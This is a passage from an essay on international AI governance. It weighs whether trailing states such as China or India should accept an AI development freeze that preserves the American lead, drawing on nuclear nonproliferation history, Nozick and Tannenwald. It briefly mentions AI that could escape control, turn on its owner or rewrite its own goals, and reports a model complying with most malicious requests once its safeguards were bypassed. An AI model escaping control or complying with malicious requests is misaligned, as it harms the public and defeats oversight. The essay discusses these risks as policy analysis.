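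Craig and Ruzicka also examine who funded the organisations that grew up around the NPT. In the treaty, the nuclear powers promised to pursue disarmament in good faith. Western governments and foundations paid for many of the dozens of agencies, think tanks and university institutes that worked on it. These organisations could press small states not to acquire weapons, or press their own funders to disarm and risk losing the money. According to Craig and Ruzicka, they mostly pressed the small states. They quote the political scientist Richard Betts, who concluded that the treaty had become "a simple demand to the nuclear weapons have-nots to remain so". An AI freeze would also need evaluators, inspectors and research institutes, and if the leading state paid for them, they would have a similar reason to focus on the danger from other countries.

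### Singh and "nuclear apartheid"

Carr criticised the satisfied powers from inside one of them, while Jaswant Singh, an adviser to India's prime minister, spoke for a state that the rules held back. Singh's *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (1998) defended the five nuclear tests that India had carried out that May.

Singh mainly argued that the recognised nuclear powers were inconsistent. They said that their weapons deterred attack. If deterrence worked in the West, he asked, "by what reasoning will it not work in India?" He would accept disarmament for everyone or equal security for everyone, but not a rule that permanently divided states into those with nuclear weapons and those without. He did not object to restraint as such, since India had proposed a nuclear freeze in 1982.

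Singh also objected to the timing of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, after the nuclear powers had conducted more than 2,000 tests and had less need of new ones. An AI halt that began just after the leader finished training its next model would face the same objection. In 1995, the members of the NPT had made that treaty permanent, which Singh thought legitimised the five existing arsenals for good. *A subtle call to greatness* describes how the American delegation outmanoeuvred a large majority of the world's states to get that result.

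Singh also pointed out that the same rule burdened states unequally. Many countries without nuclear weapons, including Japan, South Korea and members of NATO, had the protection of a nuclear-armed ally. According to Singh, only Africa and southern Asia had neither weapons nor protectors. An AI freeze could create a similar division. A close American ally might rent the most capable models from American companies throughout the freeze, while a state without that access would bear the full disadvantage of being behind.

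Leaders may also judge the danger by who holds the technology. In a review forum of the scholarly network H-Diplo/ISSF, the historian Jayita Sarkar asked why Chinese and Indian nuclear tests had made Americans fear a chain reaction of new nuclear states, when British and French tests and Israel's capability had not. She suggested that a North-South divide might be part of the answer. Trailing states can apply her question to AI by asking whether the United States would be as alarmed by a dangerous model in London as by an equally dangerous one in Shenzhen.

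But Singh was an interested party as well. A critic in the South Asian magazine Himal argued that India had been more secure in 1998 than ten years earlier, because its relations with China, Bangladesh and Sri Lanka had improved. On this account, the talk of fighting nuclear apartheid was only an excuse for the tests. Singh himself wrote that only national interest had guided India's nuclear decisions. A complaint about inequality can therefore serve a trailing state, just as an appeal to common security serves a leader.

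Singh's essay shows why China can't speak for every trailing state, though it doesn't reveal what India would think of an AI freeze. India is behind both the United States and China in AI, so an agreement that gave China equal standing with the United States could leave India's complaint unaddressed.

### Non-proliferation as collusion

Scholars have usually explained the NPT either as a cartel, in which the superpowers imposed a discriminatory rule on everyone else, or as a grand bargain, in which most states gave up the bomb in return for civilian nuclear help and a promise of disarmament. *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, 2015) combines the two in a game-theoretic model.

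The players are two superpowers and all the other states. Maddux and Macdonald (2017), in *Article Review Forum 68*, explain that most of the others prefer a world with few nuclear powers to one with many, and so comply willingly. A few want the bomb whatever the consequences, and somebody has to coerce them, which is expensive. Each superpower is also tempted to cheat by letting its own clients have weapons while its rival holds other states back.

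Until well into the 1960s, according to Coe and Vaynman, both superpowers saw advantages in letting certain clients acquire the bomb. Then France became a difficult member of NATO and China broke with Moscow. The superpowers concluded that nuclear weapons made allies harder to manage, and each became willing to enforce nonproliferation if the other did too. Coe and Vaynman call this collusion rather than cooperation because the two governments agreed in private, sometimes disguised their agreement, and acted to the disadvantage of particular states.

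A made-up example shows why the model needs both the cartel and the bargain. Suppose each superpower would pay up to 20 to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and coercing one state that is determined to get them costs 3. Coercing ten such states would cost 30, which neither superpower would pay alone. If they split the cost, each pays 15 and both gain. But with 14 such states, each would have to pay 21, so even collusion would fail.

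Coe and Vaynman therefore predicted that non-proliferation will be widespread only if the superpowers collude and most other states comply voluntarily. They found support for the theory in data on how the superpowers reacted to states that refused to join the treaty or broke it. They also concluded that the regime had substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons, which earlier studies had doubted.

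The historian Leopoldo Nuti, a reviewer in the forum, was not convinced by Coe and Vaynman's account of the motive. He thinks the superpowers came together because each could now destroy the other, and that the Soviet Union cared above all about keeping the bomb from West Germany. He cites a Soviet diplomat who said this plainly and added that an Indian or Pakistani bomb would cause no serious international tension. When India tested a nuclear device in 1974, Moscow did not criticise it. Nuti's account is in some ways more cynical than Coe and Vaynman's, because it implies that a rule supposedly protecting the whole world was aimed mainly at one country.

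On this model, if the United States and China agreed on an AI freeze and enforced it together, China would trail the United States but collude with it against other states. The states with most to fear from a cartel would then be countries such as India, Brazil and France. The model also weakens the sceptics' claim that leaders always call restraint on others common security. The superpowers preached restraint for only part of the Cold War, starting when it began to suit them, and most other states still preferred the result to a world of many nuclear powers.

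### How China replied in 2026

Chinese ministries, state media and scholars all responded to the American proposals for pacing, and they did not say quite the same thing.

China's foreign ministry spoke on 14 September, two days after Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) quotes its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, as saying that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026) reports that he also called for open and inclusive development of AI for everyone's benefit. In his published remarks, Guo neither denied that AI could cause a catastrophe nor took a position on slowing down.

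The commerce ministry was harsher, calling the essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Stan points out that the ministry treated a company executive's blog post as though it were White House policy. The ministry was also in another dispute with Washington that week. American security agencies had just accused Chinese developers of aggressively distilling American models, and the ministry had replied that the United States wanted to monopolize the AI industry.

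Amodei had said that he would support a pause if it was truly global, if others could verify it and if China took part. On 8 December, a Bloomberg reporter asked China's foreign ministry whether China would agree to joint measures of that kind. Yicai's *中方是否支持各国协作讨论暂停AI开发的有关机制？* (2026) reports the reply of the spokesperson Mao Ning, who neither accepted nor rejected a pause. She said that governments should regulate AI with precision and improve their safeguards against loss of control in good time, and that China supported practical cooperation on AI safety at the United Nations.

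Mao's answer was milder than Guo's, but they were asked about different things. Guo was responding to an essay that asked Washington to restrict China, and Mao to a proposal in which China would take part. The milder tone may mean that Beijing objects less to a slowdown itself than to one combined with containment, but two press conference answers are not enough to establish that.

State media were the most hostile. The Global Times called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI, full of provisions to contain China. Qi, in the same newspaper, saw no real dispute between American executives who want to slow down and American officials who refuse, because both want to preserve American dominance. Zhou Mi, a trade researcher whom Qi quotes, said that Americans expect other countries to treat them the way Americans would treat others.

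The Global Times also quoted several scholars of its own choosing, three of whom Stan summarises. Xiang Ligang, who comments on technology policy, said that Amodei admits he will need China's cooperation while asking for limits on its chips, computing power and models. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan, who directs robotics-related AI research in Shenzhen, argued, in terms close to securitization theory, that an AI company turns into "strategic infrastructure" once people describe AI as the technology that will decide national security and the future of civilisation.

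Scholars could speak more freely at a forum in Hong Kong, which Kanchwala (2026) covered on 3 December in *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. The speakers were advisers and academics, not China's leaders as the headline suggests. Gao Wen, a member of a national advisory committee on AI, said that "development is paramount" and that regulators should not hold back progress over any single worry. Gong Ke, head of an AI strategy institute, wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace of AI, not powerful people with vested interests.

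These scholars still took the danger seriously. Gao would restrict systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals, a concern close to the American advocates' worry about automated AI research. Gong asked for mandatory reporting of incidents, as in civil aviation. Xue Lan of Tsinghua warned that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits they have set for it. After their September summit, Washington and Beijing had announced a dialogue on AI risks and a system for notifying each other of incidents. The panel saw a role for both, though their status was unclear by December. These scholars disagree with Amodei less about what could go wrong than about who should decide how fast to go.

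### The evidence for suspicion

Sceptics can find much of their best evidence in the advocates' own publications. Amodei's September essay set out a plan that ultimately depends on Chinese cooperation. But Stan reports that the essay also urged Washington to deny China advanced chips and the machines that make them, stop smugglers, and prevent Chinese companies from using foreign data centres remotely. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, quoted by ABC News, asked from Beijing's perspective what cooperation would consist of if the United States wants help with frontier safety while restricting China's access to frontier compute.

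In May, Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) argued that tighter export controls and action against distillation could "lock in a 12-24 month lead in frontier capabilities". It also said that safety talks with China would be most likely to succeed if the United States kept a large advantage. Three weeks later, Anthropic called for a mechanism that would let leading laboratories slow down or pause together. A Chinese official who read the two documents in order could reasonably suspect that the pause was meant to preserve the lead after export controls had widened it.

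Anthropic's defence rests partly on the shared danger. The company argues that a narrow gap encourages both sides to cut corners on safety, as in the race models, and that Chinese laboratories take fewer precautions than American ones. As of 2025, only three of the 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations. When CAISI used a common technique for getting round safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for American models. If those figures are representative, keeping China behind could reduce the risk of catastrophe for everyone, including the Chinese.

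The rest of the defence does not depend on a shared danger. Anthropic also wants democracies to lead because an authoritarian government could use AI for repression and military advantage. Supporters of the export controls would therefore still want to restrict China's access to chips even if nobody could ever lose control of an AI system, so the controls fail the test that separates a safety rule from a rule that protects the leader. They may still be justified, since there are good reasons not to sell the tools of mass surveillance to a state that practises it, but Chinese officials are right that the controls are aimed at China.

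American officials have also said openly that they want to keep the lead. The day after Amodei's essay appeared, President Trump played down the calls for a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI, wins". Qi reports that Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, ruled out a moratorium because it would cost the United States its edge over China, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also stressed staying ahead. From Beijing, then, both the executives who want a slowdown and the officials who reject one appear intent on keeping the American lead.

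The advocates have commercial interests too. According to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), Anthropic filed confidentially for a stock market listing on 1 June, a week after investors valued it at $965 billion. It published its call for a possible pause on 4 June and released two new models on 9 June. The Fudan analysts suggest that talk of extreme danger also advertises how capable a company's models are. They add that Anthropic made no clear commitment to slow its own development.

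These facts are less damning than they look. Anthropic had proposed pausing only if its rivals joined, and they hadn't, so releasing new models didn't contradict the proposal. And if Anthropic had only wanted to please investors, it might not have chosen that week to say that its main work might need to stop.

Americans make similar accusations. The Fudan analysts cite David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead AI official, who accused Anthropic of using talk of risk to suppress cheaper open-source rivals. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei believes what he writes, but argues that all his proposals would benefit Anthropic and that he isn't worried enough to delay the listing. This is Carr's diagnosis applied to a company. A trailing state therefore has two interests to look for behind a proposed freeze, the country's lead over its rivals and the company's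 lead over its competitors, and a rule could serve either one without the other.

### How much the suspicion proves

A self-interested motive doesn't make a warning false. Surgeons earn money from operations, but some patients who are told they need one really do. The sensible response is to get a second opinion, because the surgeon's fee doesn't show whether the patient needs surgery. Likewise, an AI system that could escape human control would be just as dangerous if the first people to warn about it owned shares in the company that built it.

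A leader's interest in keeping its lead affects how much others can learn from its warning of a shared danger. Suppose a trailing state puts the chance of a serious shared danger at 20%. It thinks the leader would propose a lead-preserving freeze with 90% probability if the danger were real and 80% probability if it were not, because the freeze would benefit the leader either way. By Bayes' rule, hearing the proposal should raise the state's estimate only from 20% to about 22%. If the leader would have been just as likely to propose the freeze without the danger, the estimate shouldn't change at all.

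The same reasoning applies to the accusations. Suppose an observer thinks the leader's safety rationale is equally likely to be sincere or a pretext. Suppose also that Chinese state media would call it a pretext with 95% probability if it were one, and with 85% probability if it weren't. The accusation should then raise the observer's estimate of the probability that it is a pretext from 50% to about 53%. Johnson's assurance that AI companies can regulate themselves is no better as evidence about the danger, since a politician who wanted to stay ahead of China would probably say that whether or not the danger was real.

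Some sceptics leave no room for evidence against their view. Qi's experts treat both American calls for a slowdown and American refusals to slow down as proof of a wish to contain China. The Fudan analysts take a similar approach to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Early in 2026, the company refused to drop its ban on using its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, and the government barred federal agencies from using its products. Anthropic said the government's decision could cost it billions of dollars in revenue, yet the analysts read the episode as part of the company's public image. They may be right. But if neither words nor losses could ever count in the leader's favour, the suspicion no longer depends on what the leader does.

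Other statements are slightly stronger evidence because the speaker had less reason to make them. Altman had dismissed Anthropic's approach to safety as "fear-based marketing", but in September he backed Amodei's call for pacing. Kanchwala reports that both men have since said that their companies slowed internal development, and that this hurt OpenAI's competitive position. If so, the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua was wrong to predict that no company would actually slow down. Altman's change of mind should impress an American regulator more than Amodei's persistence, but it should impress Beijing less because OpenAI, like Anthropic, is ahead of its Chinese rivals and would gain from a rule that kept them behind.

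The sceptics have therefore shown that the leader's word should count for little, but this doesn't give a trailing state a reason to refuse a freeze. A government that ignored the leader would still have its own estimate of the danger. In the earlier example, the risk had to reach 14% to justify a freeze that left the trailing state in a tolerable second place, and 48% if second place was harsh. A government that put the risk at 20% would therefore have reason to accept the first freeze but not the second.

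## The view that the danger justifies a freeze only on fair terms

Someone can accept everything the advocates say about the danger and still reject a lead-preserving freeze. On this view, the danger can justify stopping AI development without justifying the ranking of states that the freeze preserves. Similarly, when a fish stock is close to collapse, a government may have to keep every boat in port. But the threat of collapse doesn't determine who should get the quotas when fishing resumes, and a rule that gives each fleet its old share needs a separate defence.

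### Nozick's principle of compensation

The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick offered a foundation for this view in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), although he was writing about individuals. He asked when people may forbid an activity that only might harm them. One of his examples is a person with epilepsy who wants to drive. This person might drive for a lifetime without hurting anyone, but others may reasonably want to stop him. In a society that depends on cars, the ban puts him at a serious disadvantage, which includes the cost of taxis. Under Nozick's principle of compensation, people who forbid a risky activity for their own security must make up for the disadvantage they impose.

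Nozick argues that people may have a right to ban a risky activity, "but only provided you compensate those to whom it is forbidden". Compensation is then part of what makes the ban legitimate. He is answering the objection that people either have a right to ban the activity, and so owe nothing, or have no such right and should allow it.

Nozick set limits on the principle. Nobody has to compensate a man for stopping him from playing Russian roulette on them. A factory's neighbours also owe its owner nothing for stopping him from using a dangerous process, if he has other ways to make a living. He loses his most profitable option, but this doesn't put him at a disadvantage compared with the normal situation.

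The MIRI researchers could say that building superintelligence is Russian roulette with everyone's lives, so a state that has to stop is owed nothing. That may be right about superintelligence itself, but a limit on compute could also restrict AI for medicine, industry and ordinary defence, and developing those is more like driving. Nozick admits that the same act can fit either description, since playing Russian roulette can also be described as having fun. Similarly, China's government might describe what MIRI calls a step towards superintelligence as developing its software industry.

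The AI case also differs from the driving case in who proposes the ban. The epileptic's neighbours are safer drivers than he is, but the leading state's laboratories are the closest to the dangerous capability. Nozick discusses a closer case, in which people each enforce justice privately, using methods that are tolerable individually but dangerous in total. He argues that others may band together to forbid the total, but that no person or group is entitled to pick who may continue. The people concerned could decide together, for instance by allocating permits at random and perhaps letting the holders sell them. By the same reasoning, a leading state couldn't exempt its own laboratories on the grounds that they got there first or that it trusts them most.

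Nozick's principle also limits what a trailing state can claim. In the earlier example, a race without catastrophe was worth 58 to the trailing state, and ordinary second place was worth 50. A freeze worth 50 deprives the state only of its chance to overtake the leader, a loss similar to the factory owner's loss of his most profitable process. A freeze worth 30 leaves the state 20 below ordinary second place, and the leader would have to compensate it for that difference.

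Getting an agreement may take more than this. If both governments put the risk of catastrophe at 10%, racing is worth about 52 to the trailing state, so it loses about 2 by accepting a freeze worth 50. The leader gains 3, because racing is worth 72 to it and the freeze 75. Nozick's principle doesn't require a payment here, but if the leader could transfer 2.5 to the trailing state, both would do better than by racing. If the risk were below about 9.4%, the leader would gain too little to cover the trailing state's loss, so no payment could make the freeze worthwhile for both. Nozick thought this was the proper result when a ban would harm the people it binds more than it benefits everyone else.

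The weakest part of the principle is the idea of disadvantage, for which Nozick admits he has no theory. Toby Handfield, in *Nozick, prohibition, and no-fault motor insurance*, infers that Nozick measures it by an objective standard. Someone who loves hunting down people who have wronged him gets no compensation for the lost thrill when an agency takes over. Presumably a government couldn't claim compensation for the lost prestige of having the world's best AI either. But the standard doesn't settle whether the normal situation for a trailing state is its present position or the leader's.

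Handfield also reads Nozick as holding that no compensation is owed to a person who threatens to do something dangerous only so that others will pay him to stop. This answers the practical worry that governments might start reckless AI projects in order to be paid to close them, though those projects would still be hard to tell from sincere ones.

### Tannenwald on temporary inequality

Nozick's examples are about people under a common ban, and he says little about how their relations might change over time. In *Justice and Fairness in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2013), the political scientist Nina Tannenwald writes about states that have lived under an unequal rule for decades. She argues that international rules can bind states unequally as long as there is a "principled basis" for the difference, but that the arrangement loses its legitimacy if the only basis is the self-interest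 of a powerful few.

The NPT rested on a bargain in which the nuclear powers promised to pursue disarmament. Tannenwald thinks the inequality may last a long time, but there has to be some prospect of ending it. States without nuclear weapons joined what she calls a transformation regime, meant to lead to a disarmed world. Many now believe it has become a status quo regime, which maintains the existing ranking for the benefit of the states at the top. An AI freeze could change in the same way. A sudden danger might excuse stopping everyone where they stand, but it is a much weaker excuse for keeping the same ranking 20 years later, and MIRI's proposed halt could last for decades.

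Tannenwald divides the complaints into those about procedure and those about distribution. The procedural complaints are partly that inspections are compulsory for states without nuclear weapons but voluntary for the recognised nuclear powers, and that no institution monitors disarmament. The distributive complaints concern who gets security and who gets the benefits of civilian nuclear technology. An AI freeze could be fair in one respect and unfair in the other. It might share medical AI generously under rules that only two governments wrote, or give every state a vote on rules that left most of them with no AI systems to run.

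A fair bargain can also become less fair after states have signed it. The NPT gives its members a right to peaceful nuclear technology, but arms controllers later tried to persuade more members to give up enriching uranium, because enrichment plants can also make fuel for weapons. South Korea, a close American ally, objected that the United States allowed Japan and European countries to enrich uranium and reprocess spent fuel while asking Seoul to do neither. In an AI freeze, the leading state could narrow the list of safe uses once the others had given up their independent programmes.

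Tannenwald argues that such grievances lead states that support the treaty to resist stronger inspections and other new duties as unfair, even when they think the measures would work. She concedes that security and economic interests also play a part, and that the treaty had lasted more than 45 years despite the complaints. Her evidence therefore suggests that an unfair freeze would be hard to tighten but would not necessarily collapse. But an AI freeze might need tightening far more often than the NPT. As Scher and colleagues point out, better methods and data quickly raise what developers can do with a given amount of compute, so a limit that is safe this year may be too high in a few years.

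### Five conditions for a fair freeze

Nozick's and Tannenwald's arguments support five conditions.

1. The freeze restricts no more than the danger requires. Anything beyond that takes away ordinary activities, and the leader owes compensation for them.
2. It applies to the leader's next step as well as everyone else's, because the leader has no right to choose itself as the one who continues.
3. Trailing states share in making the rules and in changing them. Otherwise the leader could reinterpret a fair agreement to its own advantage.
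4. Trailing states get access to the benefits of AI that is safe to use, which is the most direct compensation for what they give up.
5. The leader doesn't use the pause to widen the gap. A danger that threatens everyone can't justify improving one state's position relative to the others.

These conditions don't require equality at the start. A short freeze that left the United States ahead could meet all five. A long one would also need to offer the trailing states some prospect of a better position, for the reason Tannenwald gives.

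### How the AI proposals treat the lead

The last condition is the hardest for Amodei's plan to meet. Export controls would continue to restrict China's supply of chips, so the gap in compute could grow while both countries slowed model development.

Scher and colleagues think the loss of the American lead is justified. They want to keep restrictions on research as narrow as possible. They also want better ways to check what chips are doing, partly so that more chips can run safe applications with fewer inspections. These proposals partly meet the conditions on scope and on access to benefits.

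However, the MIRI plan might preserve more of the lead than MIRI suggests. It forbids new training runs above 10^24 operations but lets people keep using existing AI. If American models trained above that limit stayed in service, no other country could legally train equivalent models, and the plan's limits on research would make it harder to match them by other means. To give up its lead in models, the United States would have to share or withdraw them.

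*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, deals most directly with the ranking of states. The scenario is a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that both countries would work under the same capability ceiling and raise it together. He expects China to agree partly because it is losing the race, so "an enforced tie would be in their favor".

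Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the work on the scenario, said in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that one aim is to "let other companies and countries catch up to the frontier". Companies would publish how they train their models, and a ban on runaway AI research would stop the leader from accelerating out of reach. Kokotajlo sees a parallel with nuclear non-proliferation, in which a leading power restrained itself to get a deal. But he thinks the leader has a stronger reason for restraint with AI, because advanced AI could turn on the country that owns it or make it possible for a president to become a dictator at home. Nuclear weapons are very unlikely to turn on their owner, and a president couldn't easily use them to become a dictator.

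Plan A also addresses the gap that could open between two countries with equally good models. Alexander gives the example of an American economy that grows by 150% a year while China's grows by 100%. If they start level, America's is about nine times larger after ten years. The plan would therefore limit every country's growth to one doubling a year through tradable limits on compute. Yet equal growth rates preserve whatever ratio two countries start with, so equally capable models wouldn't by themselves erase a ninefold American lead in compute.

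Other countries would get data centres on their territory, access to the models and a share of the wealth. They would have almost no say in the rules, and Alexander describes them as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". He calls including them a nice gesture that isn't strictly necessary, because they can't do much with AI on their own. On Nozick's principle, however, the benefits are part of what would give the United States and China the right to forbid India or Brazil to build advanced AI.

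Even between the two main powers, Plan A leaves rule-making largely to bargaining. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* describes a 2031 episode from the scenario in which a Chinese company finds a promising way for models to keep learning on the job. Chinese regulators think it is fine, but American regulators think it is dangerous. The two presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other until Xi Jinping agrees to a ban on both sides. The critic objects that real agreements exist to limit this kind of contest, as the World Trade Organization's dispute settlement procedure is supposed to do. If power settles every case, each new rule will usually disadvantage a state that was weaker when it signed.

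One of the scenario's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose, and that openness about research would be a significant improvement even if governments had to decide case by case. He invited critics to propose something better. The critic suspects this would be hard, because any procedure that suited the United States would tend not to suit China. If so, the third condition may be the hardest to meet. A joint body in which either country could block a new restriction would be fairer to China, but it might fail to stop dangerous research in time.

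### Agreement under threat

Salib and his co-author, Simon Goldstein, want a mutual deal, since China would refuse permanent second place, but they would have Washington threaten trade restrictions to get that deal. So a government can accept that the terms should be mutual and still leave its rival little freedom to reject them.

Nozick's account of the protection racket helps to show why consent given under such a threat is not evidence of a benefit. Someone who buys a useful service is better off than if the seller had nothing to do with him, but a shopkeeper who pays gangsters because he fears they will attack him is no better off than if they had left him alone.

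A threat to restrict trade isn't quite like the gangsters' threat to attack, because China gains from trading with the United States and Washington would be withholding a benefit. But Nozick also considers a neighbour who plans an ugly building only to sell his promise not to build it. If the United States would restrict trade anyway for security reasons, lifting the restrictions is a real concession, but if it invented them as something to bargain away, China would be making concessions to remove a problem that the United States had created for the negotiation.

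One test of the terms is whether the trailing state would have had reason to accept them without the threat. In the earlier example, a state that put the risk at 20% would accept the freeze worth 50 without pressure, but would accept the one worth 30 only if trade restrictions made racing worse.

If China put the risk at only 5%, however, racing would be worth 55 to it, and it would refuse even the freeze worth 50. Its agreement would then depend on pressure rather than evidence. If the risk really were 20% and the terms were otherwise fair, the resulting freeze could have normative legitimacy but would have little perceived legitimacy in Beijing. Smaller states have less power to respond to the economic sanctions that MIRI would allow against governments that refuse to join.

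### What fairness could cost

Some critics think the demand for fairness is a distraction. Foreign Policy In Focus' *Is "It's Not Fair" a Childish Response to Being Denied Nuclear Weapons?* quotes Christopher Ford, a former American non-proliferation official, as calling an unfair outcome that prevents nuclear horrors "a perfectly good solution". In New Paradigms Forum's *Haves and Have-Nots*, Ford observes that people argue about who may have nuclear weapons in moral terms seldom applied to other technologies. According to Tannenwald, some conservative critics go further and see talk of unfairness as a cynical excuse for seeking the bomb. She answers that states that don't want the bomb make the same complaint.

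Ford is right that a government shouldn't prefer a catastrophe to an unfair treaty, but this doesn't help the government choose between two freezes that would both prevent the catastrophe.

Delay is a more serious problem for the conditional view, because the catastrophe might come while states are still bargaining. How long a trailing state should hold out depends on how much it could gain. Suppose each month of delay carries a 1% chance of catastrophe, an outcome the state values at 0, and the state can accept an offer it values at 50 or hold out for one it values at 55. It does better to take the first offer if getting the second would require more than about nine months of talks. If the first offer is worth only 30 and the second 50, it could hold out for about four years. At a monthly risk of 5%, these periods shrink to less than two months and about ten months. In a fast-moving emergency,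 then, a trailing state should forgo modest improvements and resist only terms that would leave it much worse off.

The leader and the trailing states could halt first and negotiate afterwards, but an interim halt keeps the leader ahead during the talks, so the leader has little reason to conclude them. To reassure the trailing states, an agreement might set an expiry date for the interim halt and include allowances that let them continue developing AI while the leader remains frozen.

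Closing the gap could also be dangerous if the agreement later collapsed. In the race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, two hostile states that the freeze had made equal would race without any safety precautions, and disaster would be certain. Real governments have other reasons for caution, but the model shows why a leader that cared only about survival might still fear parity. Kokotajlo adds that the world might have ten or even a hundred times as much compute by then, which would make the new race faster.

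Plan A tries to guard against this by making progress reversible. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of Kokotajlo's interview, the parties would destroy compute built since the agreement if it broke down, and each might hold kill switches for the other's compute. That would return both countries to roughly the stocks they had when they signed, so a nine-to-one ratio at signing would be restored. China would keep what it had learned from published research but lose any ground it had gained in chips. The leader could therefore accept fair terms at less risk, because the trailing state's gains in chips would last only as long as the agreement.

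Many Americans would also object to helping a government they distrust. Anthropic, for one, would rather widen the gap than close it. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, criticises Plan A for treating China as a country where AI wouldn't concentrate power by default. He thinks this makes sense only for power over the world's technological frontier, because AI could concentrate more power in the party-state inside China. Terms that were fair to the Chinese government could therefore be bad for Chinese citizens.

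This objection affects what the leader should share more than whether it owes anything. The leader could compensate China with medical and scientific AI and withhold tools made for surveillance or war, though general-purpose models make the two hard to separate. It could run the models in data centres that both countries inspect, though users would lose some privacy. Distrust of Beijing does not justify offering poor terms to India or Brazil, which would face the same limits without having given the United States the same cause for alarm.

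## How trailing states answered earlier nuclear freezes

Advocates of a lead-preserving freeze expect a trailing state to accept it once that state believes the danger. Sceptics expect the trailing state to see the freeze as a way for the leader to stay ahead, and those who want fair terms expect its response to depend on the terms. Five cases involving nuclear weapons can test these expectations. In each, leading states proposed or defended a limit, cited a danger to everyone, and would have kept some or all of their lead for years. This section covers the danger they claimed in each case, the lead they would have kept, and what the trailing states said and later did.

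### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, its representative Bernard Baruch told the new UN Atomic Energy Commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead". According to Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he said that there was no adequate defence against the bomb and that war harmed victors, losers and neutrals alike.

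Baruch proposed an International Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage all dangerous atomic activities and license and inspect the rest. Only the Authority could do research on atomic explosives. The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and hand over its know-how, but only once the control system was working and penalties for violations were in place. No great power could use its UN Security Council veto to protect a violator from punishment.

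Once fully carried out, the Baruch Plan would have ended the American monopoly. The United States would have kept its lead only during the transition, but Baruch did not say how long that would last. The order of the steps also favoured the United States. One of the Authority's first tasks would have been to survey every country's uranium and thorium, so the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory while the United States still had its bombs. The official American study behind the plan, the *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), also proposed that the United States disclose its knowledge in stages.

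Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a convention that would simply ban the bomb. According to an American government summary published by ICAAD, states would have had to destroy their stocks within three months of ratification, and the Soviet Union insisted on keeping its veto. In the UN Security Council's *Hundred and Sixth Meeting* (February 1947), Gromyko called the American proposals "one-sided" and said they came from a wish to secure a monopoly for one country. He didn't dispute the danger, and argued that a ban was urgent because the bomb was a weapon for attacking large cities full of civilians. He objected that the American proposals would make the ban wait indefinitely for the system of control.

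Each side wanted the other to bear the risk of the transition. Baruch wanted the Soviet Union to submit to inspection while the United States still had the bomb. Gromyko wanted the United States to destroy its bombs before anyone could be sure of detecting a secret Soviet programme, and the New Zealand Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control* reports that he thought the importance of inspection "greatly exaggerated". Baruch said that a country giving up a winning weapon "must have more than words to reassure it", but a country giving up its chance to build one could have made the same demand.

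The commission approved the main American principles in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union abstaining, but no agreement followed. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

Better terms might not have persuaded the Soviets to accept the Baruch Plan. According to the introduction to the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely without necessarily believing that an agreement was possible or desirable. They also had reason to wait. Gromyko called a lasting monopoly an illusion, and Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* reports that during the war the American science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant had expected the American and British lead to last three or four years at most. The Soviet test came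 four years after the first American one. If both sides expect a lead to disappear soon, the leader gives up little by offering to end it, so the trailing state gains little by accepting.

### The partial test ban

On 5 August 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground. Johnson (1996) explains that the three governments had failed to agree on intrusive inspections and settled for a ban that they could check with their own intelligence. The exemption also suited states that could already test underground.

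Moscow made the shared-danger argument plainly in a quarrel with Beijing. In July 1963, the Soviet party stated that the atomic bomb ignores class and "destroys everybody within the range of its devastating force" (quoted in Clemens, *Moscow and Arms Control*, 1965). President Kennedy warned of a world in which many countries, including unstable and irresponsible ones, had nuclear weapons.

China had no nuclear weapons when its government denounced the Partial Test Ban Treaty on 31 July 1963, before the signing. The government repeated the charge in its *Statement of the Government of the People's Republic of China* (1964), calling the treaty "a big fraud to fool the people of the world" and saying that it consolidated the monopoly of three nuclear powers. The Wilson Center's *Zhou Enlai's Discussion with a Kenyan African National Federation Delegation* (1963) records the Chinese premier's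 reasoning. Zhou said that the nuclear powers no longer needed atmospheric tests because they already had the essential data, and that they could still make, stockpile and use the weapons. He pointed out that the United States had carried out three underground tests in the month since it signed.

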